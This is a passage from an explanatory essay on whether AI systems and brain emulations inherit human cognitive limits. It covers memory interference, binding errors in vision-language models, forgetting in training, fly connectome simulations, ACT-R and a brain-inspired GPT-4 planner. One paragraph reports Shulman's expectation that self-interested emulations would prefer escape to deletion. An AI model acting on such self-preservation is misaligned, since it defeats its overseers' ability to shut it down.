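A designer could try to keep recall by cue but make the matching stricter. Raising each match score in the example to the fourth power gives Anna 16 and the others 1 each, so her share rises to 89%. *Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando et al., 2025) shows that with unlimited precision, stricter matching would improve both a system's ability to tell items apart and its ability to judge which items are alike. With limited precision the two goals conflict, because a strict measure gives all distant items a score near zero and the system can no longer tell which of them is closer.

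They work this out for two tasks. In the generalisation task, a system holds some items and has to decide which is closest to a new one. In the identification task, the new item is identical to one the system holds, and the system has to pick that one out. In the simplest case, the system treats any two items within a certain distance as similar and all others as unrelated. Let b be the share of possible items within this distance of a given item, and suppose items are spread evenly.

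With two items in store, identification is at risk only if the wrong item is also within range. This has probability b, and the system then has to guess, so its accuracy is

1 − b/2

In the generalisation task, the system is right whenever exactly one item is within range, which has probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it guesses, so its accuracy is

1/2 + b(1 − b)

| Share of items that count as similar (b) | Generalisation, two items | Identification, two items | Identification, ten items |
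|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 55% | 11% |

The setting that generalises best with two items (b = 0.5) picks the right one of ten only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Nurisso and colleagues consider this limit universal and report also finding it in a small trained network, an image-recognition network and large models that handle both pictures and text.

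The proof assumes that a system answers in one step from a single measure of similarity. A computer can use two steps, first searching by cue for the ten best matches and then reading each exact record to check the details. It can then start from a partial cue and still recover exactly what it stored, but it needs an index and time for the checks. Some errors will remain, because the search may miss the right record, and checking can't help if the cue fits two records equally well.

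The Transformer already combines the two kinds of memory to some extent. It keeps every word of its input at a numbered position but finds the relevant ones by comparing their content. In the standard design, it compares each word with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. Its memory doesn't fade, which shows that recall by cue doesn't require fading. Interference is harder to remove because it comes from the same matching that makes partial cues useful.

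### Why shared skills get in each other's way

Skills can overlap as memories do. Reading an email and following a conversation both use a person's knowledge of what words mean. Practicing either one improves this shared knowledge, so the person learns both faster than if the two skills relied on separate knowledge. But someone who reads an email while a friend is talking will probably lose track of one of them, because both tasks need the same representation for different words at once.

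Psychologists have often blamed people's difficulty doing several things at once on a central control mechanism that many tasks rely on. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes an alternative explanation, that tasks compete for the representations they share. It also notes that neural networks tend to develop shared representations on their own when their tasks have a common structure. The best amount of sharing depends on whether the network's environment rewards fast learning or multitasking.

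*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) tested this in deep networks. The researchers varied how much different tasks shared units within a network. Networks with more overlap learned faster but made more errors when they did several tasks at once. Networks with 0% overlap of this kind still made some errors, so removing it did not eliminate interference.

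The trade-off is hard for a single brain to avoid, but an artificial network can be copied. An operator can train one network on both tasks, so that each benefits from practice at the other, and then run two copies, one for each task. This takes twice the hardware and works only for independent tasks, such as translating one letter while summarising another. A system that has to compare two objects in the same picture must combine information about both.

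### Mixing up objects

Suppose a system has to recognise objects that come in ten colours and ten shapes. It could have a separate detector for each of the 100 combinations, or ten detectors for colours and ten for shapes. The 20 shared detectors need fewer resources, and they let the system generalise. If it learns that red objects are dangerous, it can apply this to a red triangle even if it has never seen one. Cognitive scientists call such a representation compositional.

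The shared detectors are ambiguous when there are two objects. A red square and a blue circle activate the same detectors (red, blue, square and circle) as a blue square and a red circle. Keeping track of which features belong to the same object is called the binding problem. People solve it largely by attending to objects one at a time. When they have to answer before they can do that, they sometimes see combinations that aren't there, such as a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle.

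Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for the same failure in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They asked GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 whether a picture contained a target object among up to 50 others. The models were always right when the target had a unique colour. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and much less often with more. The models also counted accurately up to about five objects and much worse from six. That limit is close to the number of objects people can take in at a glance.

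A model with room for only a few objects might give similar results. To distinguish this limit from a binding problem, Campbell and colleagues varied how many features the objects shared. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for example, make it easy to report a yellow X by mistake. The models made more errors in describing scenes with more of these trios. They also counted better when every object had its own colour and shape. In a puzzle about pairs of objects, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 91% to 99% when each pair appeared in a separate image.

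These errors suggest that the models had learned compositional representations, because a model with a separate detector for each combination of features would not mix them up. Campbell and colleagues therefore expected that a model could learn to avoid the errors either by giving up its shared features, which would make it generalise less well, or by processing objects one at a time.

### Do newer models still fail?

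Models from early 2025 still had trouble. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) gave people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same visual puzzles. In a task with 37 geometric concepts, the models tended to do worse on concepts that took people longer (a correlation of −0.73). People stayed accurate on hard problems by slowing down and looking at one thing after another, which these models apparently could not do. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy also fell as the number of distracting objects increased.

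The strongest models of 2026 have largely overcome this failure in simple displays. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models whether a display contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, about what guessing would give. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both right 98% of the time.

Wick also measured how much text the models wrote before they answered, in tokens (words or pieces of words), as a rough equivalent of the time people take. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for every extra letter, but hardly any more when the target could be identified by its colour. It seems to have achieved its accuracy by taking longer, much as people do. Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens and did just as well, so a long written search is not necessary for 32 letters.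 The experiment can't show what Opus 4.8 did instead.

But when a display contained only vertical bars and Wick asked whether one was tilted, Opus 4.8 was right in 51 of 100 trials and otherwise reported a tilted bar that was not there. GPT-5.5 was always right. People find this task easy, so the error is not a human one. The wording of the question may have contributed, since Opus 4.8 did well in the opposite condition, where Wick asked about a "vertical" bar.

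Wick also found accurate counting, but only of one to four targets, which even 2024 models could usually manage. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested larger numbers in *Give the Model a Finger*. They measured how many dots each model could count before its rate of exact answers fell below 80%, and also used photographs of 8 to 80 objects. The table shows five of their nine models.

| Model | Exact counting range (dots) | Exact counts in photographs |
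|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 22% |

The ranges are imprecise (Grok 4.20's could be as high as 20), and Jia and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning effort where they could. Still, the differences are large enough to show that a limit of about five objects is not built into every model of this kind. Even the best models have a limit, and it is lower in real photographs.

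### What it takes to keep features together

Newer models could avoid mixing up objects either by losing their shared features or by adding something to them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, offer a way to measure what has to be added. Let O be the list of objects in a scene and Z the system's internal representation of it. The binding information in Z is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

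Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, before looking at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a scene contains either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability, so H(O) is one bit. If Z only lists the features (red, blue, square, circle), it is the same in both cases, so H(O | Z) is also one bit and Z contains no binding information.

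Huang and colleagues measured binding information in vision transformers, the networks that many vision-language models use to process images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each one separately, and often adds a single summary of the whole image. The summary contained less than half of the binding information. The patch representations together contained nearly all of it, because each one also includes the location of its features. A model can therefore have the information and still answer wrongly if it does not use the patch representations well.

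Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models keep track of objects through a spatial index that does not depend on their appearance, and that binding errors occur when this index fails. The models had learned to add a form of addressed memory to their shared features, with position as the address.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can remove the errors without harming generalisation. The researchers began with Qwen2.5-VL, a small model whose representations were clearly compositional. When it searched for a target, it attended mostly to objects that shared a feature with the target. They then trained one version to answer immediately and another to write down each object's position, colour and shape before answering.

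Both versions learned to find a single target among 50 objects. When a picture contained several targets, which should have made the task easier, only the version that listed the objects still did well. After training on pictures with up to ten objects, the immediate version's counting accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers, while the listing version still counted correctly up to 15. The immediate version evidently learned shortcuts that fitted the training pictures. This supports the prediction that a model can keep its shared features and avoid the errors if it processes objects one at a time.

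Giving a model a way to point is not enough. Jia and colleagues let their models place numbered tags on the objects in an image, with no extra training. On photographs with up to ten objects, this clearly improved only one of the nine models, from 66% to 79%. Models that placed their tags imprecisely did worse on the dot pictures when they used tags.

Shared features alone can't specify which object has which feature, so any system that uses them also needs something like a record of positions or a step-by-step search. It doesn't have to share the human limit of about four or five objects at a glance, because that limit depends on how well a system does this extra work and how much time it has.

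### Does a poor memory help a learner?

Many cognitive scientists think a short memory helps children learn language, even though it can cause mistakes. In "The dogs near the old barn bark", the verb depends on a word five places back, so a learner that remembered only the last three words would see "the old barn" and expect "barks". They reason that most words depend on others nearby, so a short memory removes only a few real rules, along with most of the coincidences that a learner might mistake for rules. It should therefore help when data is scarce.

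The classic evidence comes from Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments with small recurrent networks and an artificial language. As *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* describes them, a network with an extensive memory failed to learn basic grammatical relationships. Elman then made the network forget everything after a few words, and it learned simple rules. As he gradually extended its memory, it learned a fuller set of relationships than the network that had a long memory from the start. This approach became known as "starting small".

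Later attempts to use the idea have had mixed results. Elman also tried giving a network simple sentences before complex ones, and several teams have done something similar with Transformers and child-sized amounts of text. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) reports that these teams found no consistent benefit. In 2025, Mita and colleagues came closer to Elman's memory experiment by starting Transformers with a severely limited memory and relaxing the limit during training. Their models did better on a test of grammar, but mainly late in training, when the limit was much looser.

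Thamma and Heilbron instead gave small Transformers a memory that fades throughout training and afterwards. They multiplied the weight that the model gives each earlier token by a retention value B, which depends on the distance d:

B(d) = 1 if d < E

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) ÷ (n − E))^(1/(eα)) if E ≤ d < n

E is the size of a buffer in which memory is perfect, n is the number of tokens available to the model, α controls how steeply memory fades, and e is about 2.718. If E = 10, α = 2 and, for illustration, n = 256, the model keeps 100% of the weight up to nine tokens back, 64% at ten, 44% at 20 and 17% at 100.

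Thamma and Heilbron trained ten pairs of models on text from the BabyLM Challenge. The models in each pair differed only in their memory, which faded in one and was perfect in the other. Both started from the same random weights and read the same text in the same order. At first, fading made the models worse at predicting text, and they misspelled words because they lost track of the parts of a word. Thamma and Heilbron then added a buffer that held the last few words almost perfectly, because people's memory does this too. With the buffer, the models with fading memory did slightly better than those with perfect memory.

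With 100 million words of training text, the improvement would raise a 10% probability for the right next token to about 10.2%. Accuracy at identifying which of two sentences is grammatical rose by 2.3 percentage points with 100 million words and by 1.0 with 10 million. The gain in prediction was about the size of the difference between two training runs with different random starts, but it appeared consistently when the researchers compared the models in each pair.

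A limited memory is therefore useful for learning language from little data, but it isn't necessary. Transformers with perfect memory also learn grammar, and Thamma and Heilbron expect the advantage of forgetting to shrink when a model is trained on billions of words, because it can then learn from the data that nearby words matter most. A model may also need the limit only early in training. Elman's network and those of Mita and colleagues finished with more memory than they started with, and kept what they had learned. Children's working memory grows too, but adults can't remove the limit that remains.

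The models with fading memory were also worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. This goes against Oh and Linzen's hope that more forgetful models would predict more like human readers. Two earlier studies found that other forms of fading improved the match, so the result may depend on how a model forgets. Still, the result shows that adding a human limit can improve a model's learning without making its behaviour more human.

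### Learning new skills without losing old ones

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills that Salatiello notes in artificial networks, and the trouble with multitasking both arise because tasks share connections. Training on a new task changes those connections without preserving what the network learned for the old one.

We can see how this happens in a network with just two weights, w₁ and w₂. Suppose its output for task A is w₁ + w₂, its output for task B is w₁, and the right answer to both is 2. Both weights start at 0.

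| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| On A, then only on B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| On A, then on B mixed with old examples of A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Training on A raises both weights equally. Training on B then raises w₁ to 2, which makes the answer for B right and the answer for A wrong. The network always had the capacity to do both tasks, but nothing in the examples of B kept it from moving away from A's solution. If the trainer mixes in old examples of A, a method called replay, the errors on A push w₂ down to 0 and the network learns both tasks.

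Replay takes storage and time. Suppose a network learns ten tasks in turn, with 1,000 examples each. Without replay, it processes 10,000 examples. If it goes through all the earlier examples again with every new task, it processes 55,000. Replaying only 100 examples from each earlier task reduces the total to 14,500 but protects the old skills less reliably.

Designers can also reduce the overlap between skills. Popular Science's *To Build Multitasking Robots, Mimic The Human Brain* describes simulations in which modular networks forgot less than others because they could learn a new skill in one module without changing another. Complete separation would prevent overwriting, but the network could then use nothing it had already learned to help it learn a new skill.

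Any brain or program that keeps several skills in the same changeable connections faces this conflict. Programs have an extra safeguard because a developer can save the network before teaching it something new and restore that copy if an old skill disappears. Many language models avoid the conflict during use because their weights stay fixed, but this also prevents them from learning anything lasting from their conversations.

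## Would a close copy of the brain keep its faults?

If a whole brain emulation works, it forgets as the original person does, whether or not its builders know what causes the forgetting. Psychologists who model the mind, by contrast, write their own rule for forgetting and can change it.

### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and simulating it. Recording has to come first because mapping destroys the brain. Researchers measure the activity of neurons in a living animal, using electrodes or molecules that glow when a neuron is active. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice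 to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the contact points between them).

To turn the map into a running program, researchers need a rule for how each neuron behaves. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up the signals it receives while the total slowly leaks away. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Suppose the threshold is 10, each signal adds 4, and the total halves every 10 milliseconds. Three signals that arrive together bring the total to 12, so the neuron fires. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the total goes from 4 to 6 to 7, so the neuron doesn't fire. Researchers can then adjust the unknown settings until the program's activity matches their recordings.

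A faithful copy of the brain keeps human biases because it goes through the same internal steps. If a person who hears an anchor of 100 estimates 44 when the right answer is 40, the copy should also estimate 44. If it answered 40 instead, its builders would have reason to look for a mistake in their work, because the copy would have failed to reproduce the person's error.

Copying only what a person says gives a different result from copying the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report that it could not. It would also misremember the event wherever the writer does.

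### How far emulation has got

Nobody is close to copying a human brain. The largest piece that researchers have mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 16,000 identified cells, and that people have fully checked 104 of the neurons. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

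Max Schons, who led that project, nonetheless thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he writes that the idea seemed absurd to him in 2023, when a Wellcome Trust report estimated that checking a map of the mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. He now thinks new methods could produce the whole map for $100 million in about five years.

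The fruit fly offers the best test for now. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of a fly's brain as leaky integrate-and-fire units. They took nearly all the model's parameters from the connectome and earlier research, and left only one free to adjust, the strength per synapse. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every run with the real connections, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths.

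The researchers also used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95, only 4 did.

The model's neurons are silent until something drives them, so a neuron that works by inhibiting others has no effect if those others are already silent. Shiu and colleagues think this is why the model failed to predict the effect of one cell type. The model also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs. Shiu and colleagues found evidence that a second cell type, which the model also got wrong, depends on signalling molecules of this kind. Human tiredness and boredom probably depend on such chemicals too. A human emulation without them might never get bored, but only because it was incomplete, and it might also lack the motivation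 to start work.

### Does it walk like a fly because it thinks like one?

Eon Systems (2026), a company that works on brain emulation, then connected a fly brain model to a simulated body through a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands out of the brain. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, agreed that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly."

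*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) shows how serious this objection is. Tuthill and his colleagues connected the brain of a worm, which has about 300 neurons, to the body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked realistically. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy if a trained component sits between the brain and the body. Lifelike mistakes are weak evidence too, because the trained component could be making them.

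*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) used no training. The connectome included the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, and the neuron settings were those Shiu's team had published. Two fixed rules linked the 172,433 neurons to a simulated body. The simulated fly had to find 32 sources of odour behind walls in nine arenas, and it reached 95% of them. The fly reached 18% when the researchers rewired the network so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. It reached only 2% when they replayed the original leg movements with the senses switched off, so in the original runs it had been responding to its surroundings.

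This copy was still far from complete. The researchers tested 15 pathways outside the body whose function they knew from real flies, and only seven fully met the criteria they had set in advance. For example, the neuron that triggers an escape jump fired when it should, but its signal never reached the jumping muscle. In a real fly, the cells along this pathway also have an electrical connection, which the connectome doesn't show. When the researchers added that connection by hand, the signal reached the muscle.

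Their work on smell comes closest to showing a copy that keeps a fault. At first the network was worse than a fly. Any odour activated 68% of the cells that hold odour memories, compared with 5% to 10% in the animal, and the cells kept firing after the odour had gone. The researchers cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength, and the figure fell to about 7%. They then used pairs of odours, each with five input channels. They trained the network to respond less to one odour and measured how much its response to the other also weakened.

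If the two odours shared no channels, the second response weakened 13% to 28% as much as the first. If they shared three, it weakened 70% to 96% as much. Real flies also carry over what they learn about one odour to similar odours. This helps a fly avoid an unfamiliar variant of a dangerous odour, but it also makes the fly avoid some harmless ones. In the network, the carry-over came from the copied wiring without being programmed in, but only after the researchers had corrected a fault that no real fly has. An inexact copy can evidently keep the original's faults and add some of its own.

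How well any of this carries over to people is uncertain. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far, and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. These gaps may matter less for flies, whose brains are very alike and whose wiring largely determines what they do, than for mammals, because learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. If people learn some of their errors, a copy made from a human scan without connection strengths might lack those errors, but it would probably also lack the person's language and memories.

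### What better hardware would change

If a faithful human emulation existed, its speed would be the easiest thing to change. Sotala points out that a mind running only 10% faster would gain more than a month of thinking time every year.

Running an emulation faster doesn't improve its memory. Suppose a person forgets a phone number after 20 seconds. An emulation of that person running ten times as fast forgets it after two seconds, but it also dials ten times as fast on a simulated phone, so it loses the same digits. It does worse when an ordinary person reads out one digit per second, because ten seconds of its own time pass between digits and it has longer to forget the earlier ones, unless the operator pauses it in between. Adding memory chips to the computer wouldn't help either, because the emulation's working memory consists of simulated neurons, and someone would have to change those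 to improve it.

Anchoring would survive too. In the earlier example, a person stops adjusting after 12 steps because another step isn't worth the effort. An emulation feels the same effort per step however fast it runs, so it also stops after 12, only sooner. If it suspected a mistake, it could use the time saved to check its answer.

An operator could reduce the effect of anchoring by starting two copies from the same saved state, giving one an anchor of 100 and the other an anchor of 0, and averaging their answers. If the right answer is 40, the copies would answer 44.1 and 37.3, and the average of 40.7 is much closer than either. A person can't do this, because they can't return to the state they were in before hearing the first number. Each copy is still just as biased, however, and the method works only if the operator has noticed the anchor.

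Restarting a rested copy deals with fatigue in a similar way. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests saving the emulation regularly and giving each short task to a throwaway copy, started from the save at which the emulation works best. For a longer job, the operator would save a new version once the emulation had learned what the job requires. Shulman thinks this method might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

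A drawback of the method is that deleting a copy also erases anything it learned after the last save, including from its mistakes. The method also depends on copies that accept deletion. Shulman expects emulations that care mainly about themselves to prefer escape, but he thinks those that see another copy's survival as their own, or that value a shared cause above their own survival, would be willing to be deleted. Philosophers disagree about a similar case. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that they die.

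An emulation could also have a new body. *The cyborg fly* (2026) describes a simulation that kept a fly's connectome fixed but replaced the parts that move its body with engineered ones. Reflexes still worked, but coordinated movement needed extra components, which the connectome could control but whose job it could not do itself. Similarly, a person's emulation might get stronger arms without a change in judgement, and might need help to use them.

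### Could someone edit the faults out?

Removing a fault, rather than working around it, requires changing the simulated brain. Sotala and Shulman both suggest using software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. An operator who doesn't understand the brain could try many alterations on thousands or even millions of copies, keep those that do better and delete the rest. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill. That makes the proposal difficult, and also ethically troubling if emulations have experiences.

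Some harm might take years to appear, so Sotala would test the altered copies over a long period, though ten years of an emulation's life would take only about five weeks at 100 times normal speed.

This search resembles natural selection, with the advantage that an operator can make two changes at once even if each is harmful alone. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A thousand possible changes make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. A million copies would be enough to try every pair, but less than 1% of the sets of three.

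An operator who tests each alteration alone to save effort, then adds up the effects, can badly misjudge what the alterations will do together. This happens in the fly model. Before correcting the smell network, Minnick and colleagues silenced 11 types of neuron that contributed to the excess activity. Silencing one type alone reduced the share of active memory cells from 68% to 50%, while silencing any of the other ten alone left it at 66% or more, which would suggest that those ten hardly mattered. Adding up the separate effects predicts a share of 40% with all 11 silenced, but the actual share was 3%.

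If the human brain is a patchwork in which old parts have taken on new jobs, its parts probably interact at least as much. Sotala cites Loosemore's argument that a mind's overall behaviour may not be predictable from the rules its elements follow. In that case an operator could still make progress by trial and error, but more slowly.

Robin Hanson suggests that an emulation could shed the modules its job doesn't require. This looks simpler than repairing faults, since deleting a part takes less understanding than fixing it. The approach relies on the brain having many spare modules, but these also make deletions hard to test. If either of two modules can do a task, removing one appears harmless, even though the emulation can't do the task once both are gone. Two modules could also produce the same error, so removing one might not stop it. And deletion can't remove a fault from a module that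 the job needs.

Editing motivation is risky because it may change the person who wanted the edit. Sotala gives the example of an upload that is distressed by its friends' deaths and gives itself the delusion that they are alive. Afterwards, it may not want to undo the edit. Similarly, an upload that tried to cure its procrastination could remove its guilt about procrastinating but continue to procrastinate.

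Teaching may be a better remedy than editing for faults that people learn. Shulman proposes educating many copies of one emulation in different ways and keeping the best performer. An operator could, for instance, look for the most effective way to teach reasoning about probabilities without knowing where in the brain the errors arise. This seems much safer than altering neurons at random, because the brain already has ways to learn without damaging itself, but it would do little to enlarge working memory.

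### A memory with adjustable settings

Models built from psychological theory copy the brain less closely. ACT-R, a computer program that the psychologist John Anderson developed with colleagues, is among the best known. It represents knowledge as separate facts and represents skills as if-then rules, without simulating neurons. Researchers use it to predict how quickly and accurately people perform a task.

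Each fact in ACT-R has a strength, which depends on how often and how recently the model has used it:

B = ln(sum of t^(−d))

Here t is the time in seconds since each use, and d sets how fast memories decay. Modellers usually set d to 0.5. The chance of recalling the fact is

1/(1 + exp((threshold − B)/s))

where s is the amount of random noise. Suppose the model met a fact once, 100 seconds ago, the threshold is −1 and s is 0.4. With d = 0.5, the strength is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, and the chance of recall is about 4%. With d = 0, the strength is ln(1) = 0, and the chance is about 92%. It stays at 92% after a year. A programmer can remove this kind of forgetting by changing one number, which nobody knows how to do in an emulation.

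Removing decay also removes the model's preference for recent information. Suppose that a year ago the model used a friend's phone number ten times, and an hour ago it used the friend's new number once. With decay (d = 0.5), the new number is stronger (−4.1 against −6.3). Without decay (d = 0), the old one is stronger (2.3 against 0), because only the number of uses counts. A programmer who removes decay therefore needs another way to make the model favor recent information, such as storing a date with each fact.

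Interference does not disappear with decay. When the model has a cue, such as the name of a park, the cue strengthens every fact linked to it. But the more facts there are, the less it strengthens each one. For a single cue, the total strength is

A = B + S − ln(n)

where n is the number of linked facts and S is the boost that a cue gives when it has only one. The chance of recall follows the same formula as before, with A in place of B. The time needed to retrieve a fact is proportional to exp(−A). The table takes S = 3 and a retrieval time of one second when A is 0, and again assumes one use 100 seconds ago.

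| Facts linked to the cue | Recall with decay (d = 0.5) | Recall without decay (d = 0) | Retrieval time without decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 | 18% | 99% | 0.5 seconds |
| 20 | 4% | 92% | 1 second |

Without decay the model remembers far more, but still takes 20 times as long to retrieve one of 20 facts as to retrieve a single one. Raising S from 3 to 6 would make every retrieval about 20 times faster, but the ratio would stay the same. The ratio comes from the term ln(n), which is part of the theory's structure because a park's name that fits 20 facts is a poorer guide to any one of them. To remove the slowdown, a programmer would have to replace the way the model finds its memories, for instance by giving each fact an address.

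Other limits in ACT-R also differ in how easy they are to change. The model applies one rule at a time, normally one every 50 milliseconds. A programmer can easily shorten that time, but would have to build a different architecture to let the model apply several rules at once. The standard model has no boredom, so a researcher who wanted it would have to add it.

This applies to human minds only if the theory is right. Psychologists still disagree about how much forgetting over short periods comes from decay and how much from interference. If interference causes most of it, nothing in the brain would correspond to d, so people could not remember better simply by having a lower d.

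## What comes along when designers borrow only parts of the brain?

ACT-R includes forgetting because its builders wanted to explain how people think. Most engineers who borrow from the brain only want something it does well, such as catching a bad move before making it. They can copy what a brain region does without copying how it does it. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't make the carrying mistakes people make, because its designers did not copy how people add. A system that copies only a brain region's job should not inherit faults that come from how the brain does that job.

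### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

Language models in 2023 often broke rules they seemed to know. A model planning a route might move between two unconnected rooms, even though it could say they were unconnected when asked separately. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) concluded in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* that the models had many of the abilities that planning requires but did not coordinate them. Their remedy was the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which divides planning among six modules. They compare most of these modules with parts of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people rely on for planning.

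| Module | Job | Brain region with a similar role |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Proposes moves | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out what a move would lead to | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
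| Orchestrator | Decides whether the planner has reached a goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

Nothing else in MAP is modeled on the brain. Every module is the same language model, GPT-4, with its own instructions and up to three worked examples. MAP has no simulated neurons, and nothing in it makes effort unpleasant.

Mondal and colleagues tested MAP on a disguised version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player rearranges numbers in three lists. The player may move only the last number in a list, and only to a list whose numbers are all smaller. The table shows results for 24 problems with three numbers each, including tests with one part of MAP removed (ablations).

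| Method | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with two solved examples | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with examples that show each step | 42% | 22% |
| MAP | 74% | 0% |
| MAP without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| MAP without searching ahead | 32% | 0% |
| MAP without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

The Monitor matters so much because a single illegal move ruins a plan. If each move independently had a 31% chance of being illegal, only 23% of four-move plans would contain no illegal moves (0.69⁴), close to the 27% of problems that MAP solved without its Monitor.

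Using several copies of GPT-4 does not explain the improvement. When copies without separate jobs debated the answer, they solved only 25% of the problems. Searching ahead is not enough either, because tree-of-thought, an earlier method that also searches ahead, solved 6% on average. That method uses a single module to do the work of both the Monitor and the Evaluator. The TaskDecomposer was also given a good strategy for the puzzle, but the same advice raised GPT-4's best result only from 46% to 50%.

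These results support dividing the work, but they don't show that the division has to be modeled on the brain. The Actor, Predictor and Evaluator also resemble standard parts of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The Monitor has no obvious counterpart there, and Mondal and colleagues say they needed it because language models break rules. An engineer who knew nothing about the anterior cingulate cortex might well have added a rule checker for the same reason.

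The researchers did not test MAP for human biases, but they did examine the six problems it failed in one run. It failed to make progress towards a goal in all six, returned to an earlier position in five, and chose a bad intermediate goal in two. The mistakes came from three of its six modules: the Actor, the Evaluator and the TaskDecomposer. Every module used GPT-4, so the most likely source of the mistakes is GPT-4 rather than the architecture borrowed from the brain.

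A test with changing rewards suggests the same conclusion. The researchers described a set of rooms, had MAP find the best reward, and then changed the rewards. Psychologists use similar changes to find out whether an animal is acting from habit. MAP solved only 48% of these problems, but GPT-4 with solved examples solved only 54%, so the modules probably did not cause the difficulty.

MAP did become slow, as people do when they think carefully. When it looked two moves ahead, it solved 72% of the puzzles in a set of ten runs but called GPT-4 about 43 times per puzzle. Looking only one move ahead took 32 calls and solved 55%. Looking three moves ahead took 66 calls and was no better than two. Any planner that searches needs more computation to look further ahead, whether or not its designers modeled it on the brain.

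GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models often write out and check their steps before they answer, so they may need less help from separate modules. The later version of the paper, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, still presents the design as evidence that neuroscience can improve language models. The results support the claim that the idea came from neuroscience, but not the stronger claim that the design's resemblance to the brain caused the improvement.

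### Experts named after brain networks

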